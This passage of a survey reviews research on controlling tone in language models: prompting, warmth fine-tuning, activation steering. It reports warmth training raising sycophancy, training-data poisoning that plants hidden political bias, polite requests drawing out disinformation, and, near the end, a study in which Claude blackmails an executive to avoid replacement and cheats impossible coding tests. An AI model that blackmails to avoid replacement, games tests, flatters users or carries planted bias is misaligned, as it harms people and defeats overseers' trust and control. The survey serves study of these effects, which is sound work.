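Human raters scored these rewrites almost as highly as ones written by people, on both meaning and style. But Reif and colleagues had told the raters not to penalise changes of meaning that the requested style made necessary, so the scores are weak evidence that the rewrites kept the facts. Added details are often welcome in fiction but would be errors in a news report. Thirty writers tried the method for fiction and asked for text that was "warmer" or "less diabolical".

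LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, but *Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) showed that much smaller models, such as GPT-2, could also rewrite text in different styles without further training.

### Answering questions in six emotions

In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) compared instructions, examples and fine-tuning on one model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They used 80 questions. Half were about facts, such as the capital of France, and half invited an opinion. With each method, the model answered every question six times, once for each emotion (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), for a total of 480 answers per method.

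A classifier then labelled the emotion in every answer. For each emotion, precision $P$ is the share of answers with that label that were meant to express the emotion, and recall $R$ is the share of answers meant to express it that received the label. Sahler and Jentzsch combined them into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the classifier assigns the label "anger" to 60 of the 80 answers meant to be angry and to 15 answers meant to express disgust. Precision is 60/75 = 0.80, recall is 60/80 = 0.75, and $F_1$ is 0.77. The emotion score is the average of the six $F_1$ values.

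When the prompt didn't mention emotion, the classifier labelled 38 of the 40 factual answers neutral and 21 of the 40 opinions joyful. These are the best results for each way of asking for an emotion:

| Method | Emotion score | Correct factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, with a persona called Paul | 0.739 | 0.975 |
| Instruction to explain the emotion step by step | 0.533 | 0.975 |
| Six human-written examples | 0.785 | 0.975 |
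| Six human-written examples with explanations | 0.697 | 0.979 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 | 0.904 |

The persona made almost no difference, since the plain instruction without it scored 0.738. Marking off the question with symbols, as some prompting guides recommend, lowered the score to between 0.527 and 0.700. Asking for an explanation generally lowered it further, partly because the model often answered factual questions with one word and then explained that same word as an expression of several emotions.

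The human-written examples gave the best result, but adding examples did not help in itself. Six examples written by another language model, Llama 2, scored only 0.605, and examples from a collection of labelled dialogue scored 0.533, both well below the plain instruction.

### Why more examples did not steadily help

Adding human-written examples did not raise the score steadily either. A prompt with all 60 examples available for a type of question scored 0.742, and one with another set of six, written by a different author for a different question, scored 0.645. Sahler and Jentzsch reordered both sets to match the best prompt, but the scores hardly changed (0.736 and 0.646). The author or the question therefore probably mattered more than the order.

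Adding more examples doesn't help steadily, probably because the model copies more than their emotion. Llama 2's examples contained emojis and hashtags, and so did its answers. A small set of examples shows the model one writer's way of expressing anger or fear, while a larger set mixes several writers' habits, some of which the classifier may recognise less easily.

The best prompt's lead is also uncertain. Sahler and Jentzsch tried more than twenty prompts on the same questions and built each stage on the best prompt from the last. The highest of so many scores is probably high partly by chance. The best prompt beat the plain instruction by 0.047, much less than the 0.140 gap between the scores for two sets of six examples.

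### Emotion in place of an answer

The model answered every factual question correctly when the prompt didn't ask for an emotion. With 40 factual questions and six emotions, a score of 0.975 means six failures in 240 answers, and 0.904 means 23. The failures under prompting were non-answers that expressed the emotion, not false statements. In one, the model said it was sad because it didn't know the chemical formula for table salt. The fine-tuned model also failed this way, and it got the world's longest river wrong.

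Fine-tuning also damaged the language. The model repeated phrases and produced long lists of complaints, even after Sahler and Jentzsch limited the length of its answers. They blame the small training set of 96 examples, so the result is evidence only against fine-tuning on that little data.

The correctness score doesn't cover everything that an emotion can add to an answer. A model asked to express disgust has to direct it at something. It can correctly name Paris and then call the city filthy, and the answer still counts as correct despite the unrequested opinion.

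Another limit is that gpt-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and newer models may follow a plain instruction so well that examples add little. The study also measured emotion only with a small classifier and collected no human ratings. The classifier probably labels an answer containing "I am so angry" as angry even if no reader would find it convincing, and it may miss subtle anger.

### Training a model to be warm

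Companies often want a friendly tone in every answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models (Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) to be warm and tested whether this affected their accuracy.

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full instructions. GPT-4o was to acknowledge the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use "we", while keeping every fact and adding little. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals by hand. They then trained each model on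 two passes through the warm replies.

To measure warmth they used another language model, GPT-2, which estimated how likely a text $T$ was after an introduction by a friend or by a stranger. In simplified form, the score is

$$W(T) = \log \frac{P(T \mid \text{“My friend said”})}{P(T \mid \text{“The stranger said”})}$$

The full measure uses several relationships on each side, such as a mentor and an enemy. Human raters also judged the trained models' answers warmer than those of the original models.

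The original and warm models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average rise on any of the four tests with plain questions.

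The gap between warm and original models changed when the user's message contained more than the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user who feels down writes that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false. Other errors are less blunt. In an example on an Oxford Internet Institute (2026) web page, the warm model called coughing "an interesting response" instead of rejecting the myth that it stops a heart attack.

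The scoring may have missed some of the added errors. A warm Qwen model was asked in which North African country the designer Yves Saint Laurent was born, and it correctly named Algeria. It then added a false "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Algeria. A judge that checks only the country would mark this answer correct.

The training replies were supposed to contain the same facts as before, so the models weren't simply learning false answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm human writing often avoids contradicting people, and that training a model to be warm may strengthen this tendency too. Another possibility is that earlier training had rewarded warm answers over correct ones. They tested neither explanation.

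### Was it the warmth or the training?

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate whatever tone it teaches, because changing the weights to fit new data can disturb what the model learned before. Comparing warm models with the originals therefore can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of fine-tuning itself. To separate them, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with concise, direct and emotionally neutral replies.

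The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Changes in their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes from the warm rewriting would therefore mostly have remained in the cold data, which makes bad training data a less likely explanation for the warm models' errors.

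The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics, except that the warm Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter on average, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length.

But the cold control doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth, because training on concise, direct replies may improve accuracy. If fine-tuning lowered accuracy and the concise style raised it again, the cold models would look unharmed. A cleaner control is to train a model on the same replies with their tone unchanged.

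Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that control in October. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on either the unchanged replies or warm versions of them. The table averages their results on the three tests of knowledge and truthfulness that both teams used.

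| Model | Original | After training on unchanged replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with unchanged replies and 5.9 with warm ones, so warmth wasn't needed to produce the loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the data, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are mainly single questions.

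This doesn't overturn the result for the larger models. Shi and colleagues trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, whereas the cold control covered models of 32 billion parameters or more. They also used about ten times as many conversations. Two of the three tests in the table were multiple-choice in their version but open-ended in the Oxford one, and a warm tone is less able to soften an answer when the model only chooses an option. To settle the matter, someone would have to train the larger models on unchanged replies and test them with open-ended questions.

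A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports the case against warmth. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, which removed most of the general loss. One version used a warm tone throughout. An "adaptive" version was direct for mathematics, firm in disagreement, professional in medicine and warm only in emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm version scored lower than the adaptive one for all three models, and lower than the original:

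| Model | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The adaptive model was less warm than the uniformly warm model, which automatic judges of empathy scored above both the adaptive and the original model in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Shi and colleagues also question the GPT-2 measure of warmth. When people had judged which of two answers was more empathetic, the measure matched their choice only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it 80% of the time. This casts doubt on the measure but not necessarily on the earlier result, since empathy is only one part of warmth, and the Oxford team's raters had also found the trained models warmer.

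On the evidence so far, training small models on conversational data of any tone can lower their accuracy. Warmth itself probably makes models more willing to agree with false claims, especially when a user has stated them first.

### Warmth by instruction, and settings in products

Instructing a model to be warm can have similar effects without any training. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o through a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, but it dropped by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated wrong beliefs.

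Shi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model and the task. With the same kind of warm instruction, GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge fell from 0.732 to 0.620. Llama 3.1 8B's score on medical reasoning fell from 0.434 to 0.217, but its score on school mathematics rose from 0.390 to 0.646. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long prompt happened to help Llama reason. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided nearly all its losses on mathematics and general knowledge.

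These models are old, but *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic in long conversations but rarely cold. A system prompt telling them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them fail more often to acknowledge a user's feelings appropriately. About half of the new failures were severe. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of the four models that received it. So instructions still affect tone and accuracy together in current models, although the test doesn't show how well those models express a requested emotion.

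Chatbot makers offer a choice of tone. OpenAI has had a help page on customising ChatGPT's personality since 2025, and services such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots designed for friendship and romance. Companies rarely disclose how they produce a tone. If a setting only adds an instruction, it can be turned off or reworded at once, but a tone that comes from training stays in the model's weights. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model more sycophantic.

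Mistakes may also be harder to notice when the tone is friendly. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a study by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add examples to a model's training data can also change its tone on one subject without changing it on others. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, demonstrated this on Alpaca, a small model trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. The poisoned model answered questions about the chosen subject as if each came with a hidden request for a negative answer. This behavior came from training, so neither the user nor the company running the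 model would see any such request.

With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative responses about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 examples, these were the results for three subjects:

| Subject | Negative responses, clean model | Negative responses, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% |

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was hardest to shift because the model had already been trained on so much discussion of it. The attack also worked in the other direction, raising the share of positive responses about abortion from 35.5% to 73%.

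The poisoned model's quality was practically unchanged on unrelated questions, so an ordinary quality test wouldn't expose it. Its quality on questions about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, but Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources. The poisoning changes the content of the answers as well as their tone. A negative analysis of a health care plan, for example, takes a side and may rely on selective or invented facts.

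The best defence Yan and colleagues tested was to have ChatGPT rate every training example, then remove the low-quality ones before training. This reduced negative responses about Biden and OpenAI to about a clean model's level, but it worked less well for abortion. Adding to each question a request for accurate and unbiased answers had almost no effect on Alpaca. On a poisoned version of gpt-3.5-turbo, it reduced negative responses about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. These results come from 2023 models poisoned in a single way, so the filter may not catch better-disguised examples.

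### Polite requests for disinformation

The tone of a request can also affect whether a model complies with it. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models for misleading social media posts on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. The requests were polite, neutral or impolite. Two of the researchers checked all 19,800 responses and counted those with false or misleading claims.

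| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 94% |

In the three older models, politeness increased compliance and rudeness reduced it. Rudeness had the larger effect on davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, but not on davinci-002. GPT-4 complied nearly every time, so the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Describing gpt-3.5-turbo in the system prompt as a "helpful assistant" instead of just an assistant also removed most of the effect, and even impolite requests then succeeded 94% of the time.

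Vinay and colleagues used only one wording for each tone, and the impolite one also mentioned a lack of time, so rudeness may not explain the whole difference. They suggest that the models had learned from human conversations in which people respond better to courtesy. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Both newer models sometimes added a warning that a post was false, but a malicious user could delete it. Vinay and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards and fact-checking in the models, common standards for testing them against emotional prompts, and public education about manipulative content. They did not test any of these measures.

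## Changing tone through a model's internal activations (from 2023)

Researchers can also change a model's tone without editing its prompt or weights, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations while it writes. PPLM also changed activations, in 2019, but it had to calculate a new correction for every word. Researchers calculate a steering vector only once, and can then multiply it by a larger or smaller number to strengthen or weaken the tone.

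### From contrasting texts to a vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds something to that list. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the newest token into logits. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token. To make and use a steering vector, researchers usually follow these steps:

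1. They collect pairs of texts that differ in tone but otherwise as little as possible.
2. They run the model on each text and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. In each pair, they subtract the activations for the unwanted tone from those for the wanted tone. They then average the differences.
4. While the model writes something new, they add a multiple of this average to its activations at the same layer.

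In symbols,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right], \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the two texts in pair $i$, $a(x)$ stands for the activations for text $x$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. $v$ is the vector, $h$ stands for the activations as the model writes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and a researcher wanted to make its writing calmer:

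| Subject | Calm text | Angry text | Calm minus angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic closes | (1, 5) | (5, 6) | (−4, −1) |
| A bus is late | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (−4, 1) |
| Average | | | (−4, 0) |

The first number is high in angry texts, and the second depends mostly on the subject. Averaging cancels the differences in the second number, so the vector changes only the first. If the model is partway through an angry sentence about a clinic and its activations are at (5, 6), applying the vector at strength 1 moves them to (1, 6), close to the calm text about the clinic. A strength of 3 moves them to (−7, 6), which is so far from any text in the table that the later layers may produce nonsense.

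In a real model, the vector also includes anything else that differs consistently between the two sets of texts. If the angry texts all blame somebody and the calm ones don't, the vector will reduce blame along with anger. Some side effects are harder to foresee. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion steering on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, also activated Chinese-language tokens.

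### "Love" minus "Hate"

In the simplest version, from *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a number they found by trial and error, and added the result to the activations at the start of a prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", which is loving but makes no sense as a reason for hating someone.

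They also tested whether steering could make a model continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. These are the results for OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

| Method | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| Prompting | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
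| Activation Addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| PREADD, a decoding method | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |

In Turner and colleagues' table, FUDGE, which reweights candidate words during writing, turned positive text negative 10 percentage points more often than their own method, Activation Addition, at nearly the same perplexity. This contradicts their claim that the only method that beat theirs at this task made the text much less fluent. With Llama 3 8B, Activation Addition turned negative text positive 66.9% of the time, the highest rate in the comparison. But the similarity between opening and continuation fell from 0.43 to 0.28, so the continuations had probably strayed from the subject.

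The effect on toxicity was small. The average score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 with OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 with Llama 3.

Turner and colleagues also checked whether steering damaged a model's knowledge, using nearly 30,000 sentences with a missing word. The probability of a correct answer barely changed when they added a vector that made the model talk about weddings. They didn't repeat the test with a sentiment vector, which seems more likely to change what a text claims.

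### Turning example pairs into one direction

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, a different team from the one behind DExperts, built vectors from the kind of examples that people put in prompts, such as a toxic comment and its polite version. The model processes the examples once, and the program then compresses them into a single direction. For each pair it joins the last token's activations from every layer into one long list, $h(x_i)$ for the original and $h(y_i)$ for the rewrite. It then finds the direction $u$, of length 1, that maximises

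$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(u\cdot\left[h(y_i)-h(x_i)\right]\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of pairs. The sum is largest when $u$ lies along the differences, so if the pairs all differ in a similar way, $u$ lies close to their average. During writing, the program adds a small multiple of $u$ at every layer and rescales the activations to their original length, which stops them from growing unusually large.

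These results are from detoxifying ParaDetox sentences with Falcon 7B and making negative Yelp sentences positive with Llama 7B, using only five example pairs. The word overlap scores, out of 100, compare the output with a human rewrite for ParaDetox and with the original sentence for Yelp.

| Method | ParaDetox: toxic outputs | Word overlap | Yelp: positive outputs | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
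| No examples | 79.8% | 72.6 | 35.8% | 78.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 73.1% | 73.6 | 63.4% | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 52.8% | 61.4 | 65.9% | 66.9 |
| In-context vector | 34.8% | 65.8 | 75.3% | 68.3 |

The vector changed the tone more than prompting or fine-tuning did, but its outputs overlapped less with the comparison texts than prompted outputs did. Increasing the vector's strength reduced both toxicity and overlap. However, prompting worked badly on these early models. Nearly three quarters of Falcon's outputs were still toxic after five examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that follow instructions well.

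In one printed example, a vector for a more reserved style neutralised the tone well, changing "5 stars, I love it!" to "Rated at five stars, I like it". This keeps the rating and the approval but weakens the feeling. The vector for positive sentiment did worse. It turned "you don't deserve any animals!" into praise for "a wonderful person and a great pet parent", which reverses the judgement and adds a claim about the reader, as sentiment transfer often did in 2017.

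### Combining several vectors

Because vectors are lists of numbers, a program can add or subtract several at once. Liu and colleagues did this with the same five-star review:

| Change requested | Output |
|---|---|
| Less positive | "4 stars, I hate it." |
| Less positive and less formal | "1 star, dont like it." |
| Less formal and less emotive | "5 stars, it's okay." |
| Less positive, more formal and less emotive | "Rated 5 stars, it meets my expectations." |

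The last output has roughly the requested combination of styles and keeps the rating, but in the first two the rating fell along with the sentiment, which changes a fact. Similarly, steering the model to be less positive, emotive and formal turned a remark about a very nice dress into a complaint that it was too expensive. Liu and colleagues tuned the strength of each vector and reported only examples, which don't show how often such combinations succeed.

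### How strength affects news summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured how far they could raise the strength before the text deteriorated. They made vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and focus on a chosen topic. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters then wrote three-sentence summaries of news articles at strengths from −5 to 5, where negative values push the text towards the opposite property.

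For comparison, they also prompted the model for each property, for example by telling it to emphasise positive outcomes. The table shows results for the smallest model. Sentiment is scored from −1 to 1, and reading level is the US school grade the text suits.

| Method | Sentiment | Reading level | Topic score | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 | 14.29 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
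| Steering, strength −1 | −0.30 | 13.72 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt for the opposite property | −0.30 | 15.15 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 12.58 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Prompt for the property | 0.27 | 10.35 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 | 10.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 | 11.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering changed the sentiment about as much as the prompt did. At strength 2 it had a much larger effect, but the summaries were also worse. Braun and colleagues measured quality by comparing the summaries with human ones, using word overlap and embeddings, and by counting repeated pairs of words. With the sentiment vector, similarity to the human summaries stayed level between strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. With the toxicity vector, similarity dropped sharply above a strength of 1. They suggest that safety training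 suppresses toxic text until the vector is strong enough to disrupt the model's writing in general.

Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the text, and combining it with steering gave the best results. With a matching prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 in either direction, well below the point where quality starts to fall, moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5. Steering alone required a strength of about 1.5 for the same change.

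On these curves, the model can make a summary clearly more positive or negative before measured quality drops. But the measures don't detect some serious errors. Braun and colleagues print three summaries of an article about the airline Finnair, at steering strengths of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, all within the apparently safe range. In the unsteered summary, people criticise Finnair, which admits that it did fly over Ukraine. In the positive one, Finnair receives praise and admits that it did *not* fly over Ukraine, "a great relief for passengers". In the negative one, Finnair suggests that a lack of air travel in the region may have caused the MH17 disaster. These summaries come from the smallest model, which probably makes mistakes without steering too, but the sentiment vector would be expected to change criticism to praise.

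A later version of the study, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), covers 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters and adds summaries of conversations and scientific papers. It reports that at high steering strengths, the model first invents facts that suit the requested property, then repeats words associated with it. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for readability, probably because simplifying a sentence need not change its claim.

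Larger models tolerated stronger steering, but they also responded better to prompts. Prompting them controlled the text about as well as steering did, with little loss of quality. Using steering alone therefore makes the most sense for small models that follow instructions poorly.

Braun and colleagues also checked whether a vector for one property changed the others. Steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. The other vectors had little effect on unrelated properties at moderate strengths. They steered only one property at a time, so this is only indirect evidence about steering several at once.

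### EmoVec and eight emotions

In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (August 2026), Yong, Chang and colleagues steered three models towards eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. Their system, EmoVec, builds its vectors from neutral and emotional answers to the same question. One scenario describes a partner who has spent much of a couple's emergency fund without asking, and ends with the question "how do you feel inside?"

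GPT-4o rated the emotion in each answer from 0 to 100. It also compared the content of steered and unsteered answers. These are the averages for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Strength | Emotion | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o's content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The other two models improved by similar amounts, from 70.5 to 82.6 and from 71.3 to 85.7. Scores for individual emotions rose less steadily. For Llama 3.1 8B, disgust scored 61.6 at strength 5, 54.2 at strength 10 and 63.1 at strength 50. The unsteered answers were already quite emotional, since GPT-4o's instructions describe scores from 61 to 80 as "strong and vivid". The experiment therefore doesn't test whether steering can neutralise a feeling, only whether it can intensify one.

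The content scores are hard to interpret because the perfect scores at strength 0 presumably compare each answer with itself. EmoVec's models choose words partly at random, so even two unsteered answers to the same question would differ. Some of the drop to 0.918 may come from this randomness. Comparing two unsteered answers would show how much. The further drop between strengths 5 and 50 is better evidence that stronger steering changes the answer, though embedding similarity would fall even if only the tone changed.

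Yong and colleagues say three people rated both emotional intensity and preservation of meaning, but the paper gives results only for intensity. The claim that EmoVec largely preserves content therefore relies on automatic scores. For intensity, GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with those of two human raters, but the correlation for sadness was 0.57.

An example from a test on mental health questions suggests that steering can change a model's advice in ways those scores don't measure. A user says that life has become meaningless and every day is the same. The unsteered model warns that such feelings may harm mental health if they persist. The steered answer sounds more sympathetic, but the part printed in the paper replaces this warning with reassurance that the feelings do "not mean there is something wrong with you". On average, Qwen's score for emotional richness in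 this test rose from 66.1 to 78.8, while its score for completeness barely changed (85.0 to 84.5).

### Two problems with EmoVec's description

The published equations probably don't describe what the program does. They begin with $\Delta_{e,t}$, the difference in activations between an emotional and a neutral answer for emotion $e$ in scenario $t$. They then subtract the average difference for that emotion:

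$$\Delta'_{e,t} = \Delta_{e,t} - \bar{\Delta}_e$$

In the standard method, this average is the steering vector. In the two-number example, the differences were (−4, −1) and (−4, 1), and their average was (−4, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), which contain no information about anger. Yong and colleagues describe this remainder as noise from the scenarios. But their next equations remove the largest components of that noise and use the main direction of what is left as the emotion vector.

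A vector made this way shouldn't reliably produce the right emotion, but EmoVec's vectors mostly did. The equations also conflict with a plot in the paper, where the processed differences for each emotion form a separate cluster. Subtracting each emotion's average would centre all eight clusters on the same point. Most likely, the program keeps the average and the paper misdescribes the calculation. The released code could confirm this.

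The second problem is the choice of the last layer. Let $W$ be the matrix that converts the final activations into logits. Adding the vector there gives

$$z' = W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

The term $\alpha Wv$ gives each word in the vocabulary a bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the text so far. Models usually rescale the activations just before multiplying them by $W$, so the size of the bonus varies, but the vector always favours the same words. If it favours "exhausting", it does so in a sentence about grief and in one about a bus timetable. DExperts also adjusts the logits, but its adjustment depends on the text so far. When researchers add a vector at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can also combine it with the context.

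Liu and colleagues' detoxification test suggests that such a bonus can account for much of a vector's effect. When they applied their vector only at the last layer, 38.4% of outputs were toxic, compared with 34.8% when they applied it at every layer. Applying it only at a middle layer had almost no effect (78.6% of outputs were toxic), though the strength may have been too low for a single layer.

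Yong and colleagues chose the last layer because a simple classifier could detect depression in social media posts most easily from the later layers. But the classifier's accuracy levelled off over the last third of the model, so this result only weakly supports using the final layer alone. The layer where an emotion is easiest to detect also isn't necessarily the best place to add one.

### When emotions become steerable

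A model may be able to express an emotion before researchers can control that emotion with a vector. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) saved copies of the model CrystalCoder throughout its training. They briefly fine-tuned each copy on dialogue, then steered it towards six emotions and had ChatGPT rate the results.

The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Even before that, the model could write angrily when prompted to. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and steering towards them gave inconclusive results even at the end of training.

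She and her colleagues attribute the delay to how the model represents each emotion. Adding a vector works only if a single direction separates, say, angry text from other text. Halfway through training, the direction they extracted for anger was still mostly noise. However, they added the vectors at the same strength and in the same ten layers for every emotion, so other settings might have worked better for the delayed emotions.

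### When steering changes behaviour

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. The researchers had Claude write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Unlike EmoVec's equations, this subtraction keeps what distinguishes one emotion from the others.

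Activations along the emotion vectors depend on meaning as well as on emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the number of milligrams changed these activations. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that training Claude to be an assistant had shifted its activations towards "brooding" and "reflective", and away from "playful" and "spiteful". They stress that these findings don't imply that Claude feels anything.

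Steering with the vectors changed Claude's behaviour as well as its tone. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered trials. Sofroniew and colleagues used this early version because the finished model too often recognised the scenario as a test.

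| Steering (strength 0.05) | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

With the "angry" vector, the blackmail rate peaked at a low strength and then fell, because at high strengths Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that the effects of emotion steering don't simply increase with strength, and that some emotions improved both a model's performance and its safety.

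Steering Claude towards warmer emotions also made it more sycophantic, much as training for warmth did in other models. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed and suggested a test. The model steered towards "loving" called the paintings "a profound gift". Steering away from "happy", "loving" or "calm" reduced sycophancy but made the answers harsher.

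Steering sometimes changed behaviour without visibly changing tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, Claude cheated in 30% of attempts, writing code that worked on the test lists but could give wrong answers on others. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" raised this to 100%. Claude wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat when steered away from "calm", but its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion when steered towards "desperate". A classifier that measured only tone would probably have missed the change in the second case.

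## How readers respond to text whose tone has been changed (from 2023)

People usually soften a text to affect its readers, for example by making them less angry or more willing to listen. Classifiers and embeddings can't measure these effects, so researchers have run experiments with people. Most of the rewrites they tested changed more than tone, so it is hard to tell whether tone caused any effect they found.

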